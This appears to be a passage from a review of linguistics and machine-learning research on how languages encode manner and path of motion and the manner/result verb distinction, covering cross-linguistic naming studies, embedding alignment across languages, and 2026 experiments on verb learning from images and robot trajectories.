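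Verb-framed languages, such as Spanish, usually put the path in the main verb, while satellite-framed languages, such as English, usually put it in a particle or prefix, such as "into". The classification is based on everyday usage rather than what the grammar allows. English also has path verbs, such as "enter", "descend" and "cross", but most are borrowed from Romance languages, and speakers don't usually use them to describe motion in conversation.

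Verbs of handling show the same contrast. Talmy compares the ordinary Spanish and English ways of saying that someone put a thing somewhere or removed it:

| Spanish verb | English equivalent |
|---|---|
| *poner* | put onto |
| *meter* | put into |
| *quitar* | take off |
| *sacar* | take out of |
| *juntar* | put together |
| *separar* | take apart |

The six Spanish verbs correspond to only two English ones, and those two add little information because the particle already determines which one to use. English speakers can replace both with a verb of manner, as in "I twisted the cork into the bottle" and "I twisted the cork out of the bottle." In these sentences, only the particle shows whether the cork went in or came out.

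Manner and path also differ in how much of an event an observer has to see. Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy (2016), in *Generating Simulations of Motion Events from Verbal Descriptions*, wrote explicit rules for motion verbs and used them to animate simple shapes. Sliding and rolling balls both change location while staying in contact with the floor, but only the rolling ball changes orientation. A hopping ball repeatedly loses contact with the floor and regains it. These conditions hold throughout the movement, so a short stretch from the middle is enough to identify the manner. The rule for "enter" tests at each step whether the ball is in the room yet, so a clip that stops before the ball crosses the threshold shows rolling but not entering.

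### Languages that fit neither type

In the third of Talmy's three original types, the verb expresses what kind of thing is moving. The Californian language Atsugewi has one verb root for the movement or location of small shiny round things such as hailstones, another for slimy lumpish things such as toads, and another for runny, unpleasant material such as mud or guts. A speaker says that guts blew into a creek by combining the last root with a prefix for the wind and a suffix for movement into liquid. Talmy later reduced the three types to two, according to the *Written Interview on my Work conducted by Iraide Ibarretxe* (2005). Atsugewi and English are both satellite-framed in the newer scheme because they express the path outside the verb root, although their verbs have little else in common.

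Languages with serial verbs are harder to classify. Their speakers can put several verbs in one clause without marking any of them as subordinate. For example, a Mandarin speaker can say *piāo jìn*, "float enter", of the bottle. Talmy classed Mandarin with English, treating *jìn* as a particle like "into", but *jìn* can also be the only verb in a sentence, meaning "enter". *What makes manner of motion salient?* (Slobin, 2006) proposes a third type, "equipollent", for languages that give manner and path equal grammatical weight. Mandarin and Thai are common examples.

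Other languages mix strategies. Persian speakers mostly use path verbs, but they also have compounds like *dar-āmadan*, "in-come". Even in Spanish, the textbook verb-framed language, many everyday sentences combine a manner verb with a phrase for direction. Linguists usually limit the restriction in Spanish to motion across a boundary. Speakers can say that a bottle floated towards a cave, much as in English, but they avoid a manner verb when the bottle enters the cave.

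Given these criticisms, Talmy's types are better understood as tendencies than as strict categories. Slobin emphasizes how much attention speakers pay to manner, which is a matter of degree. Manner is easy to mention in satellite-framed languages because a speaker can express both manner and path in one compact clause.

Languages also seem to lack some arrangements. Talmy found no language whose main system of motion verbs expresses the ground. English has "emplane" and "deplane", in which the root refers to the aeroplane, but no language seems to have a full set of such verbs for houses, liquids and so on. Talmy could not explain the gap, but it suggests that languages cannot group the elements of an event in just any way, which limits how far Gentner's relational relativity can go.

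### Naming the same films

The typology describes sentences, and very different sentences can describe the same events. To compare the meanings of individual verbs, researchers show the same films to speakers of different languages and record which films receive the same verb. Languages may distinguish events along different dimensions, for example by speed in one language and by posture in another, or they may use the same dimension but draw the boundary between two words at different points along it.

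Walking and running offer a good test because a physical break separates them. As a treadmill speeds up, a person walks faster and then switches to a run, in which both feet leave the ground at once. For *Talking about walking*, Malt, Gennari and colleagues (2008) filmed a student on a treadmill at different speeds and slopes, and speakers of English, Dutch, Spanish and Japanese named the movement in each clip. In all four languages, the main boundary between verbs fell where the gait changed, and people's judgements of how similar the clips were showed the same break. The languages agreed even though English and Dutch are satellite-framed and Spanish and Japanese are verb-framed.

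This result counts against a strong reading of Gentner's argument, because at least one pair of actions does seem to have a natural boundary between them. But most pairs of actions, such as strolling and striding, have no comparable boundary.

*Human locomotion in languages*, by Malt and colleagues (2014), extended the work to 36 clips of people moving in more varied ways, with speakers of the same four languages. The names mostly followed physical similarities between the movements, and the languages differed mainly in how many distinctions their speakers named. Malt and colleagues conclude that the categories are probably partly universal and partly language-specific. They note that the boundary between arm and torso also recurs across languages, so such agreement occurs with parts of objects as well as with actions.

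The number of distinctions a language makes may depend partly on its type. Slobin, Ibarretxe-Antuñano and colleagues (2014), in *Manners of human gait*, filmed people moving in natural settings and collected descriptions in English, Polish, French, Spanish and Basque. Walking, running, crawling and unusual gaits such as skipping formed separate clusters in the five languages. Speakers of the two satellite-framed languages, English and Polish, tended to use a greater variety of verbs, though the languages within each type also differed considerably.

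#### Cutting and breaking

The largest of these studies is about how people handle objects. In *The cross-linguistic categorization of everyday events*, Majid, Boster and Bowerman (2008) showed 61 short videos to speakers of 28 languages from many families and regions. Most of the clips showed someone damaging or dividing an object, for example by slicing a carrot, tearing cloth, snapping a stick or smashing a plate with a hammer. The researchers counted two clips as alike in a language if its speakers used the same verb for both. They then looked for the dimensions that best accounted for the groupings across all the languages.

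The main dimension was how predictable the place of separation is. Someone slicing a carrot with a knife decides where it will come apart, but someone hitting a plate with a hammer has little control over where it cracks. English speakers call the first cutting and the second breaking. Further dimensions distinguished tearing from the other events and snapping from smashing. These dimensions were broadly similar across the languages, but the number of verbs and the boundaries between them differed. An event in between, such as splitting a carrot with a karate chop, may be grouped with cutting in one language and with breaking in another.

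Pooling languages tends to bring out what most of them share and can hide exceptions. Stephen Levinson described one in Yélî Dnye, which is spoken on Rossel Island in Papua New Guinea. Its speakers cover most cutting and breaking with three verbs, which distinguish severing something along the grain, severing it across the grain, and separating it messily whatever the grain. These verbs sort events along a different dimension, rather than just drawing a different boundary on the scale of predictability. The choice of films also limits the findings, because clips of cutting and breaking cannot show whether speakers of some language use the same verb for breaking and for an action that nobody filmed.

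Still, 28 languages is a large sample, and most of them differ in where the boundaries between verbs fall. Two video encoders can rank pairs of actions by similarity in much the same order, and so have a high rank correlation, even if the verbs of two languages would divide those actions at different places. A test of which verb applies to each action would show a disagreement that is not present in the similarity scores.

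#### Tight and loose fit

Melissa Bowerman and Soonja Choi studied how English and Korean sort the same actions into different, overlapping categories. English speakers distinguish putting one thing *in* another from putting it *on* another. Korean speakers use the verb *kkita* when the two things end up fitting tightly together, whichever is inside the other, and use other verbs for looser arrangements.

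| Action | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Cassette into its case | put in | *kkita* |
| Apple into a bowl | put in | *nehta* |
| Ring onto a finger | put on | *kkita* |
| Cup onto a table | put on | *nohta* |

English speakers group the cassette with the apple, while Korean speakers group it with the ring, so adjusting a boundary cannot turn one system into the other. Bowerman and Choi had children and adults describe actions of joining and separating objects in English, Dutch and Korean. Even the two-year-olds, the youngest children tested, grouped the actions more like adult speakers of their own language than like children their own age learning another language. This is better evidence for relational relativity than the treadmill or broken-plate examples, and it concerns actions that children perform and watch every day.

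People can notice how tightly objects fit together without learning Korean. Hespos and Spelke (2004), in *Conceptual precursors to language*, found that five-month-old infants in English-speaking homes noticed the difference between a tight and a loose fit. English speakers can also describe the difference with a verb such as "wedge" or "jam". Languages differ in whether the ordinary verb requires speakers to attend to it.

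### Bottles and jars

Names for objects also vary across languages, so showing that names for actions vary *more* requires measuring both. Mandarin speakers use *yizi* for a hard chair but not for an upholstered one, whereas English speakers distinguish a chair for one person from a sofa for several. In a picture-naming study, every Spanish speaker called a clothes hanger *percha*, but only a third of Italian speakers gave the most common Italian name.

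In *Knowing versus Naming*, Malt, Sloman and colleagues (1999) asked speakers of English, Spanish and Mandarin to name pictures of 60 household containers and sort them by similarity. Speakers of the three languages grouped the containers quite differently when naming them. The Mandarin word *ping*, for instance, covers many things that English speakers divide between "bottle" and "jar". But they largely agreed about which containers were similar. *The Relation of Similarity to Naming* reports the same pattern for Chinese and English speakers with 60 common containers, and Ameel, Storms and colleagues found it among Dutch- and French-speaking Belgians, who share a country and presumably use similar containers.

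So speakers of different languages draw different boundaries between containers but agree about which ones are similar, as they do with cutting and breaking. The 28-language study does not prove on its own that verbs are unusually variable, since the names for bottles and jars also vary.

Gentner's natural partitions hypothesis is a partial answer. On this hypothesis, perception picks out individual objects, so everyone sees a bottle as a separate thing, whatever they call it. Languages differ only in which separate things share a name. With the floating bottle, there is also the question of which elements of the scene the verb includes. The container studies therefore count against the idea that concrete nouns mean the same thing everywhere, but not against the idea that objects are easier to isolate.

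Containers may also be a poor sample of objects. People make them in every intermediate shape, so no natural gap separates bottles from jars, whereas few animals are halfway between a dog and a horse. A fair comparison would use actions and objects that vary equally continuously, which none of these naming studies did.

### Comparing meanings across 41 languages

Films cover only a few kinds of event. Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, compared a wider vocabulary using word embeddings trained separately on the Wikipedias of 41 languages. They took the words for 1,010 everyday meanings from a dictionary database. Like the rank correlations described earlier, their measure, semantic alignment, compares similarities within each system instead of comparing the embeddings directly.

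To compare "Tuesday" with Danish *tirsdag*, the procedure finds the 100 words from the list that are closest to "Tuesday" in the English embeddings, such as "Thursday", "week" and "March". It translates them into Danish and looks up how similar each translation is to *tirsdag*. If $N_i(c)$ is the set of nearest neighbours of meaning $c$ in language $i$, the alignment from language $i$ to language $j$ is

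$$a_{i\to j}(c)=\operatorname{corr}_{\,n\in N_i(c)}\big(\cos_i(c,n),\ \cos_j(c,n)\big)$$

where $\cos_i$ and $\cos_j$ are cosine similarities within each language and "corr" is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation. The procedure then starts from the Danish neighbours and averages the two results. "Tuesday" aligns well. "Beautiful" and French *beau* do not. English "colourful" and "delicate" have similarities of 0.55 and 0.51 to "beautiful", but their French translations score only about 0.2 with *beau*, whose own closest neighbours include the words for "brother" and "father".

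#### Where actions rank

Of the 21 areas of vocabulary, quantity, time and kinship scored highest. Words to do with the house scored lowest, basic actions and technology second lowest, and motion third lowest. Animals ranked fifth and the physical world seventh, while farming and vegetation were near the bottom.

Common actions thus rank about as low as household artefacts and well below animals. This fits the container studies, which had already shown how much the names of artefacts vary. It also gives Gentner limited support. Animals are among the clearest examples of things that are distinct before language names them, but the scores for natural things vary widely from word to word. "Dog" scored 0.37 and "wind" 0.38, while "feather" and "branch" scored 0.12, slightly below "move" at 0.14.

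The order of the categories is not very stable either. An earlier version of the study, Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan's *Quantifying Semantic Alignment Across Languages* (2018), covered 55 languages and counted only the neighbours that two languages had in common. In that version, animals and common actions both ranked in the middle and food ranked near the bottom, whereas food ranked slightly above the middle in the later study. Quantity, time and kinship ranked highest under both methods, but the gap between animals and actions was not clearly present under both.

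Thompson and colleagues also found that the 340 verbs had lower alignment scores on average than the 480 nouns. Only prepositions and conjunctions scored lower than verbs. Word class accounted for 16 per cent of the variation in alignment. But the nouns include days of the week, months and words for relatives, which have some of the highest scores of all and do not name objects. Removing those words would probably narrow the gap. Comparing verbs with names for physical objects alone would be more informative, but the published averages do not include that comparison.

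#### Different meanings or noisy verbs

A low score does not always mean that two languages differ. When Thompson and colleagues compared English with English, using embeddings trained on two different collections of text, the average score was only 0.53. Scores ranged from 0 for "rustle" to 0.98 for "thirty". Since an English verb can score 0 even when compared with itself, some of the low scores for verbs across languages must come from rare words and unstable embeddings. To measure how much verb meanings vary between languages, we would need to compare the cross-language scores with separate same-language baselines for verbs and nouns.

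The measure's scores correlated modestly with people's ratings of how well 201 Dutch and English words translate each other (0.33), and with similar ratings for 192 Japanese and English pairs (0.29). Averaging the Dutch and English words within areas of vocabulary raised the correlation to 0.60, so the scores are more trustworthy for groups of words than for single words.

Thompson and colleagues argue that misalignment is not just noise, because languages align better when their speakers have similar cultures, live closer together or share more history, and random error would not produce that pattern. This argument is good for vocabulary in general but weakest for actions. Cultural similarity predicted alignment best for food and drink (0.29), time (0.27) and animals (0.26), and worst for a group that included motion and basic actions, where the relationship was not statistically significant.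 But shared history among the Indo-European languages predicted alignment about equally well across areas of vocabulary, so the low scores for action words are probably not all noise.

Verbs may also score low because they have more senses. English speakers wash their clothes and their faces but brush their teeth, while Italian speakers use *lavare* for all three, so each word appears in some contexts where its translation does not. Thompson and colleagues found that words with more senses align less well, and differences in how often people use a word have a similar effect.

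Talmy's typology suggests another reason the scores could be low. A dictionary gives "enter" for *entrar*, and the two verbs describe much the same events, but in conversation English speakers more often say "go in" or "come in". The embedding for "enter" therefore reflects more formal contexts than the one for *entrar*. The embedding for "put" averages over putting on, putting in and putting together, for which Spanish has separate verbs. The scores could therefore be low even if speakers of the two languages agreed completely about what happened. A researcher could check this explanation by testing whether motion verbs align better between two verb-framed languages than between a verb-framed and a satellite-framed one, after allowing for shared ancestry.

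Studies also disagree about concreteness. Thompson and colleagues found no significant relationship between how concrete a meaning is and how well it aligns across languages. In *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, Lewis and colleagues (2023) used models trained on Wikipedia articles in 35 languages and found that concrete meanings vary less than abstract ones. This is closer to what Gentner would expect. But actions such as kicking are concrete too, so concreteness and word class need separate tests. In Thompson and colleagues' data, the effect of word class did not depend significantly on concreteness.

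#### Translating words without a dictionary

Word translation tests the same idea more demandingly, because a system has to pick out the right word from the whole vocabulary of the other language. The usual method looks for a rotation that places one set of embeddings on top of the other. Given pairs of known translations with embeddings $x_k$ and $y_k$, it chooses the matrix

$$W=\arg\min_{W^\top W=I}\ \sum_k \lVert Wx_k-y_k\rVert^2$$

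and then translates a new word by finding the embedding in the other language that is nearest to $Wx$. The condition $W^\top W=I$ allows rotations and reflections but no stretching, so the cosine similarities within each language stay exactly as they were. The method can succeed only where the two languages already arrange their words in similar ways.

Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, examined a version that starts without any known translations and found that, among word classes, accuracy was lowest for verbs. This agrees with the scores from Thompson and colleagues, but it too has an explanation unrelated to events. A Spanish verb has dozens of forms, while an English verb has only a few, so a system can find the right verb in the wrong form and get no credit. The embeddings also gave each word a single list of numbers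 regardless of the sentence, which works especially poorly for words with many senses.

Together, the results from the two methods make it fairly likely that verbs align less well than nouns between separately trained embeddings. It is still unclear how much of this difference comes from the way languages group events.

### Do speakers see motion differently?

Spanish speakers often leave out how something moves, such as by floating, but the evidence mostly suggests that they notice and remember it no less well, at least when they are not preparing to speak. In *Does language guide event perception?*, Papafragou, Hulbert and Trueswell (2008) tracked the eyes of English and Greek speakers as they watched short animations, such as a man skating to a snowman. Greek speakers, like Spanish speakers, often put the path in the verb. When the viewers knew they would have to describe the scene, English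 speakers looked early at the skates and Greek speakers at the snowman. When they only had to watch and remember, the two groups looked at much the same things while the event unfolded, and they remembered it about equally well.

In *Motion events in language and cognition*, Gennari and colleagues (2002) reported a compatible result for English and Spanish speakers. The two groups did not differ in their memory for the films, but their similarity judgements followed the pattern of their language if they had first described the films aloud. Slobin calls this "thinking for speaking", the attention people give, while putting a thought into words, to whatever their language requires them to express.

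People who speak a verb-framed language can see the manner of a motion even when a sentence omits it. A model trained only on text or captions has just the description, so it gets no indication from "the bottle entered the cave" that the bottle was floating. An image-text model also has the picture, but training does less to make it represent manner if its captions rarely mention it.

### Do models follow the pattern of each language?

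Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether language models or captioning models express manner and path in the same parts of a sentence as speakers of each language do. The nearest work studies text written by people. In *A frame semantics based approach to comparative study of digitized corpus*, Lakhfif and Laskri (2020) aligned a chapter of *The Hobbit* with its Arabic translation and labelled the parts of each motion event. The chapter is often used for such comparisons because English has many manner verbs, such as "clamber" and "leap". The study classes Arabic, by contrast, as verb-framed. Lakhfif and Laskri argue that the differences are systematic enough to describe as relations between standard types of situation, such as moving in a direction, arriving and leaving. A corpus labelled this way could provide the correct answers for a test of models.

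One test would show a captioning model silent clips of bottles floating into caves and people running out of rooms, ask for captions in English and Spanish, and count how often the main verb expresses manner or path. The results would be compared with captions that native speakers wrote directly in each language. Translated captions would be unsuitable because translators often keep the structure of the source sentence, and a model could learn that habit from them.

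Some failures would be easy to recognise. A model that followed the English pattern of "The bottle floated into the cave" might write *La botella flotó en la cueva*, which is grammatical but normally means that the bottle was floating around inside the cave the whole time. A caption with the correct verb, *entró* ("entered"), would not establish that the model had detected the moment when the bottle went in. A language model could choose that verb just because Spanish writers often use it with bottles and caves.

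## How an action is done and what it brings about

The contrast between floating and entering also appears in actions that involve no travel. Wiping a table means moving a cloth over it, while cleaning a table means making it cleaner, by whatever means. Two experiments from 2026 suggest that a machine needs different evidence to learn verbs like "wipe" than verbs like "clean". Both experiments depend on sorting verbs into these two kinds, which is harder than it seems.

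### Manner verbs and result verbs

In *Lexicalized Manner and Result Are in Complementary Distribution*, Levin and Rappaport Hovav (2008) define manner verbs, such as "run", "hit", "shovel" and "sweep", as those that specify how someone carries out an action. Result verbs, such as "fill", "open", "empty" and "die", specify the outcome. A verb's class depends on what the verb implies in every use. People usually wipe a table to get it clean, but they can wipe it and leave it sticky, so "wipe" is a manner verb. "Clean" is a result verb because a dress has to end up cleaner, whether someone soaks it, pours bleach over it or uses any other method that works.

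On this account, a result is a change along a single ordered scale. Warming soup moves up a scale of temperature, and an ascending balloon moves up a scale of height. Path verbs such as "enter" therefore count as result verbs. Manner verbs describe changes that don't fit on one scale. Waltzing involves a repeated pattern of arm and leg movements, and the dancers may finish where they began.

Levin and Rappaport Hovav claim that a verb encodes a manner or a result but never both, a claim they also defend in *Reflections on Manner/Result Complementarity* (2010). Their explanation is that a verb's meaning combines a general template with a root, the part that distinguishes it from other verbs of its type. With $x$ as the agent and $y$ as the thing that changes, the two templates are

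$$[\,x\ \text{ACT}_{\langle\text{manner}\rangle}\,]\qquad\qquad [\,[\,x\ \text{ACT}\,]\ \text{CAUSE}\ [\,y\ \text{BECOME}\ \langle\text{state}\rangle\,]\,]$$

The root of "wipe" modifies ACT, and the root of "clean" supplies the state after BECOME. A root can fill only one of these slots, so no root can specify both how an action is done and what it brings about. A phrase can specify both, as in "wiped the table clean". A single word can too, if different parts of it fill the two slots. In Lakhota, a language of the North American plains, the stem *-blečha* means "shattered" and the prefix *ya-* means "with the mouth", so *ya-blečha* means to break something with the teeth.

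If the claim is right, it limits how languages can group the elements of an event, much as the absence of motion verbs built around the ground does.

### "Cut", "climb" and "drown"

Levin and Rappaport Hovav argue that "cut" is only an apparent counterexample. Cutting seems to require both a sharp edge and a separation, but the verb has two uses. The basic use encodes only the separation, since people can cut an orange with a laser beam or by dropping it onto a blade, and a climber's rope can cut on a rock with nobody holding anything. In "she cut at the rope", the verb encodes only the handling of a blade, and the rope may remain intact. Someone who kept dropping an orange onto a knife would not be cutting *at* it. In *Manner and result*, they treat "clean" the same way, since a person can spend the morning cleaning without getting anything clean.

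"Climb" can describe clambering without going up, as when people climb down from roofs, or going up without clambering, as when planes climb. "Kelly climbed the tree" is a harder case, because Kelly apparently does both. Levin and Rappaport Hovav argue that people infer the upward direction from how people normally deal with trees. In support, they found sentences in which someone "climbed the rope ladder" from a ship into a rowing boat below, with no "down" to indicate the direction.

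The analysis of "cut" is persuasive, but if every verb that seems to encode both manner and result can be split into two uses, no verb could refute the claim. Beavers and Koontz-Garboden (2012), in *Manner and Result in the Roots of Verbal Meaning*, found a way to test whether a verb has two such uses. If "drown" had a manner use, it should make sense to say that Jane drowned Joe but nothing is different about him. If it also had a separate result use, it should make sense to say that a governor drowned a prisoner without moving a muscle, by failing to halt the execution. Both sound contradictory. By contrast, it makes sense to say that a man destroyed his car without moving a muscle, by leaving it on a neighbour's lawn until it fell apart.

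Rappaport Hovav later answered that "drown" describes being submerged, and that hearers only infer the death. McNally and Spalek, in *Grammatically relevant aspects of meaning and verbal polysemy*, report that the evidence for this included lettuce drowning in oil. They take no side on "drown", but their own comparison of English and Spanish verbs supports using such figurative examples. The answer is still not convincing, because if death were only an inference, a speaker could say without contradiction that Joe drowned this morning and is now having lunch. The answer is also hard to extend to "guillotine", "braise" and "throw", which Beavers and Koontz-Garboden also count as encoding both manner and result.

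They argue that "drown" has a single root that contains both the manner and the result, so they keep the original claim's limit of one root per verb. But the rule appears to have exceptions as a claim about what verbs can mean.

Experiments on models require only that verbs tend to encode either a manner or a result, but the exceptions affect how researchers classify verbs. *A Scalable Tool for Measuring Manner and Result Verbs* (2026), which uses a language model to label verbs for research on child language, lists the standard tests. One is whether the verb can appear without an object, as "weep" can in "Anna wept all day" but "break" cannot in "the child broke". Beavers and Koontz-Garboden point out that this test detects only results. A verb that encoded both a manner and a result would fail it, so a researcher would classify it as a result verb, like "break".

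### Learning verbs from before-and-after pictures

Pictures from before and after an action show what it changed but little of how it was done. In *Learning Words by Simulating Worlds*, Ma, Ding and colleagues (2026) reasoned that a model trained to predict such pictures should improve most on result verbs.

Each training example was a triple of a before-image, a short description of an action and an after-image. The model was a single network that reads a sequence from left to right and predicts what comes next. Its visual part had already trained on photographs, but it had to learn every word from scratch. The order of the sequence determined the task:

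| The model receives | The model predicts |
|---|---|
| Before-image, after-image | Description |
| After-image, before-image | Description |
| Before-image, description | After-image |
| After-image, description | Before-image |

For a picture, the model predicted the embedding of each successive patch and was trained to match the right patch rather than others in the same batch. Most of the results come from 488,703 artificial triples, for which a language model proposed actions for ordinary photographs and an image generator edited each photograph to show the outcome. Ma and colleagues also took 351,044 triples from real videos, using the first and last frames of each action.

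They measured learning by surprisal, which is low when the model expects a word and high when it does not:

$$s(w)=-\log_2 P(w\mid \text{images, preceding words})$$

If the pictures show a whole banana and then a sliced one, and the model gives "slice" a probability of one in eight, the surprisal is 3 bits. At one in four it is 2 bits, because surprisal falls by one bit each time the probability doubles.

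#### Verbs and nouns

In the version of the training that gives the cleanest comparison, the model learned only from the item it had to predict, so the baseline never predicted a picture. The model with image prediction spent half its training on descriptions and a quarter on each direction of picture prediction. The test included verb–noun pairings from training and new pairings of familiar words.

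| Surprisal in bits | Without image prediction | With image prediction | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbs, familiar pairings | 8.25 | 7.82 | 0.43 |
| Nouns, familiar pairings | 1.68 | 1.65 | 0.03 |
| Verbs, new pairings | 8.58 | 8.33 | 0.25 |
| Nouns, new pairings | 5.32 | 4.82 | 0.50 |

Image prediction clearly helped, even though it halved the model's training on word prediction. Verbs gained more than nouns only in the familiar pairings, although Ma and colleagues conclude that the gains are concentrated on verbs. In new pairings, nouns gained twice as much as verbs. Nouns may have had little room to improve in familiar pairings, where the model already predicted them well. On the real videos, nouns and verbs gained about equally.

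The evidence on learning speed favours verbs more clearly. In the best settings, verbs reached half of their eventual improvement in about 340 training steps instead of 500, while nouns took about 440 instead of 490.

#### Manner and result

Manner and result verbs also differ mainly in how quickly the model learns them. With picture prediction in both directions, result verbs reached their milestones in about 28 per cent fewer steps and manner verbs in about 5 per cent fewer. By the end of training, both kinds had gained almost the same amount, 0.63 bits for result verbs and 0.58 for manner verbs.

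The speed figures probably exaggerate the contrast. Ma and colleagues defined each milestone as a share of the improvement on its own learning curve. Since manner verbs ended up 0.58 bits better, their halfway point was harder to reach than the baseline's, but reaching it took about the same time. If speed were measured against a fixed level of surprisal, manner verbs would have been learned faster too.

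In the first of two control experiments, Ma and colleagues shuffled the descriptions among actions that started from the same photograph, but only in the picture-prediction examples. The shuffled model trained on the same pictures, yet its word predictions depended less on which outcome it was shown. So the benefit comes from linking actions to their outcomes and not just from extra practice with pictures. But the benefit was about the same for manner and result verbs, which the original hypothesis did not predict.

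In the second, the researchers replaced one picture with an unrelated one at test time. For a model trained to reconstruct the before-image, an unrelated after-image raised the surprisal of verbs in familiar pairings by 5.04 bits, while an unrelated before-image raised it by only 0.16 bits. This training sped up verb learning the most, but the resulting model hardly used the before-image. It seems to have recognised a sliced banana rather than a change from whole to sliced. The artificial triples make this easy, because the generator drew each after-image to show a recognisable outcome. A model trained to predict the after-image relied on both pictures about equally for verbs, so the shortcut depends on the training.

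### What a robot's movements add

In *Lost in Reconstruction*, Li, Jangir and colleagues (2026) compared before-and-after pictures with a record of the movement between them. They used BridgeV2, a collection of recordings in which people steer a robot arm by remote control and describe each task in their own words. Each recording contains seven numbers per time step: three for the hand's change of position, three for its rotation and one for whether the gripper is open. They kept 27,271 recordings, whose descriptions used 17 different verbs.

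They asked how much the pictures and the movement each reveal about the verb. The measure is mutual information, the amount by which seeing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$:

$$I(Y;X)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the average surprisal of the verb for someone who knows only how common each verb is, and $H(Y\mid X)$ is the average surprisal once they have also seen $X$.

Suppose a robot opens drawers, closes drawers, wipes tables and pats tables, each equally often. Without any evidence, there are 2 bits of uncertainty about which action it performed. Pictures from before and after identify opening and closing, but the table looks the same whether the robot wiped it or patted it. That leaves 1 bit of uncertainty half the time, or 0.5 bits on average, so the pictures provide 1.5 bits. The arm's path distinguishes wiping from patting, but if the drawers face in all directions, opening and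 closing both appear as straight lines, so the path also provides 1.5 bits. Together, the two sources identify the action and provide all 2 bits. Each source provides 0.5 bits that the other doesn't, and the remaining 1 bit is available from either.

In the robot recordings, the verbs had 2.717 bits of uncertainty. Li and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the verb from the arm's trajectory, from the first and last frames, or from both, and used the classifiers' errors on new episodes to estimate how much information each input gave about the verb. The trajectory provided 1.260 bits, the frames 1.483 and the two together 1.542. The trajectory therefore added 0.059 bits to the frames, and the frames added 0.282 bits to the trajectory. About 1.2 bits were available from either source.

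So the movement contains some information that the pictures lack, but not much. These estimates depend on how good the classifiers are. DINOv2, an image encoder already trained on a huge number of pictures, encoded the frames, while the classifier had to learn to interpret the trajectories from these recordings alone. A better trajectory encoder might extract more information from the movement.

The total is the sum of a contribution from each verb, shown here for six of them:

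| Verb | Initial uncertainty | Trajectory alone | Frames alone | Both | Added by trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| move | 0.528 | 0.157 | 0.189 | 0.213 | 0.023 |
| put | 0.526 | 0.134 | 0.143 | 0.161 | 0.018 |
| fold | 0.252 | 0.143 | 0.189 | 0.187 | −0.001 |
| sweep | 0.170 | 0.162 | 0.166 | 0.165 | −0.001 |
| push | 0.034 | 0.011 | 0.008 | 0.014 | 0.005 |
| slide | 0.025 | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.003 |

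"Fold" fits the expected pattern for a result verb, one that names an outcome, since folded cloth looks folded and the trajectory adds no information. "Sweep" is a typical manner verb, one that names how an action is done. It can be identified almost perfectly from its trajectory, but also from two still frames. Sweeping probably takes place in settings that suggest the action, just as a knife and a loaf suggest slicing.

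### Turning movements into tokens

Many robot policies build on language models, which output one token at a time from a fixed vocabulary. A separate program, the tokenizer, therefore converts the arm's movements into tokens for training, and the policy's tokens back into movements when the robot acts. Simple tokenizers separately round each of the seven numbers that describe a movement. FAST compresses the trajectory roughly as audio software compresses sound. A VQ-VAE learns a codebook of typical movements and how to rebuild the trajectory from the codes.

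Developers usually judge tokenizers by how closely the rebuilt numbers match the originals. A tokenizer that does well on this measure can still discard details that determine which verb applies. A slight change in when the gripper closes has little effect on the average error but may be the difference between pushing a can and picking it up, while a wide detour on the way to the can produces a large error without changing the verb. Li and colleagues found that tokens from all three kinds of tokenizer contained less information about the verb than the raw trajectory, and that stronger compression generally lost more.

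The proposed remedy, SALT, is a VQ-VAE with an extra training objective. A language model with fixed weights receives the codes for a whole episode and must produce the instruction the person wrote. When it fails, training adjusts the codes. Movements that people describe in similar words therefore tend to get similar codes. For example, one code came to represent mostly turning, and it also covered episodes with the instruction "lever vertical to front", which describes a turn without using the word.

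Li and colleagues then trained three copies of a small robot policy that differed only in their tokenizer. They tested each in 96 simulated attempts at four tasks.

| | Verbs identified | Score with all verbs weighted equally | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw trajectory | 58.0% | 53.0 | not tested |
| SALT | 58.7% | 39.1 | 71.9% |
| VQ-VAE | 54.5% | 37.3 | 42.7% |
| FAST | 50.7% | 30.3 | 31.2% |

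SALT restores overall accuracy to that of the raw trajectory, but it recovers only a small part of the loss when every verb counts equally. The instructions seem to have improved accuracy mainly on the common verbs, as we would expect when "move" and "put" make up 65 per cent of the episodes.

The gain in completed tasks is large, 69 successes against 41 for the ordinary VQ-VAE, at almost the same reconstruction error. But it is poor evidence that distinguishing verbs makes robots more capable. Three of the four tasks use the verb "put" (a spoon on a towel, a carrot on a plate, an aubergine in a basket), and the fourth is to stack one block on another. The instructions also name objects and places, so SALT's codes may have improved for reasons unrelated to verbs. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established why the policy improved.

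### Does the evidence decide which verbs a learner learns?

Together, the two studies suggest that models learn result verbs from pictures of outcomes and manner verbs from records of movement. Results on the real videos used by Ma and colleagues seem to support the claim about result verbs, since image prediction saved 0.28 bits on result verbs and 0.15 on manner verbs. But in the same descriptions, it also saved 0.25 bits on nouns that appeared with result verbs and 0.17 on nouns that appeared with manner verbs. Clips of opening and filling may just be easier to learn from, whichever word the model has to predict.

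The evidence supports the second half less well. "Move" and "put" provide about two thirds of the information that the trajectory adds to the frames, and neither is clearly a manner verb. Levin and Rappaport Hovav list "put" among the result verbs. Frequency explains this well, because each verb's contribution is weighted by how often it occurs, and these two verbs account for about two thirds of the episodes. Relative to their frequency, "push" and "slide" do benefit from the trajectory, as the account predicts. For "push", the trajectory raises the information from 0.008 bits to 0.014. However, each of these verbs has fewer than 200 episodes.

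Frequency is less of a problem for Ma and colleagues' main comparison, which tests the same verbs with and without image prediction. It could still affect the size of the gain, since they did not match manner and result verbs for training frequency. Their classification of verbs is also debatable, because they list "chop", "carve" and "braid" as manner verbs, though it would be odd to say that someone chopped an onion and nothing is different about it. If such verbs also encode results, the true difference between manner and result verbs could be larger than the one they measured.

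Two still images leave out most of the movement in a video, so a model trained on them has little chance to learn how strolling differs from striding. This model's slower progress with manner verbs may therefore be due to the missing frames, and a model trained on the whole video might learn manner verbs as easily as result verbs.

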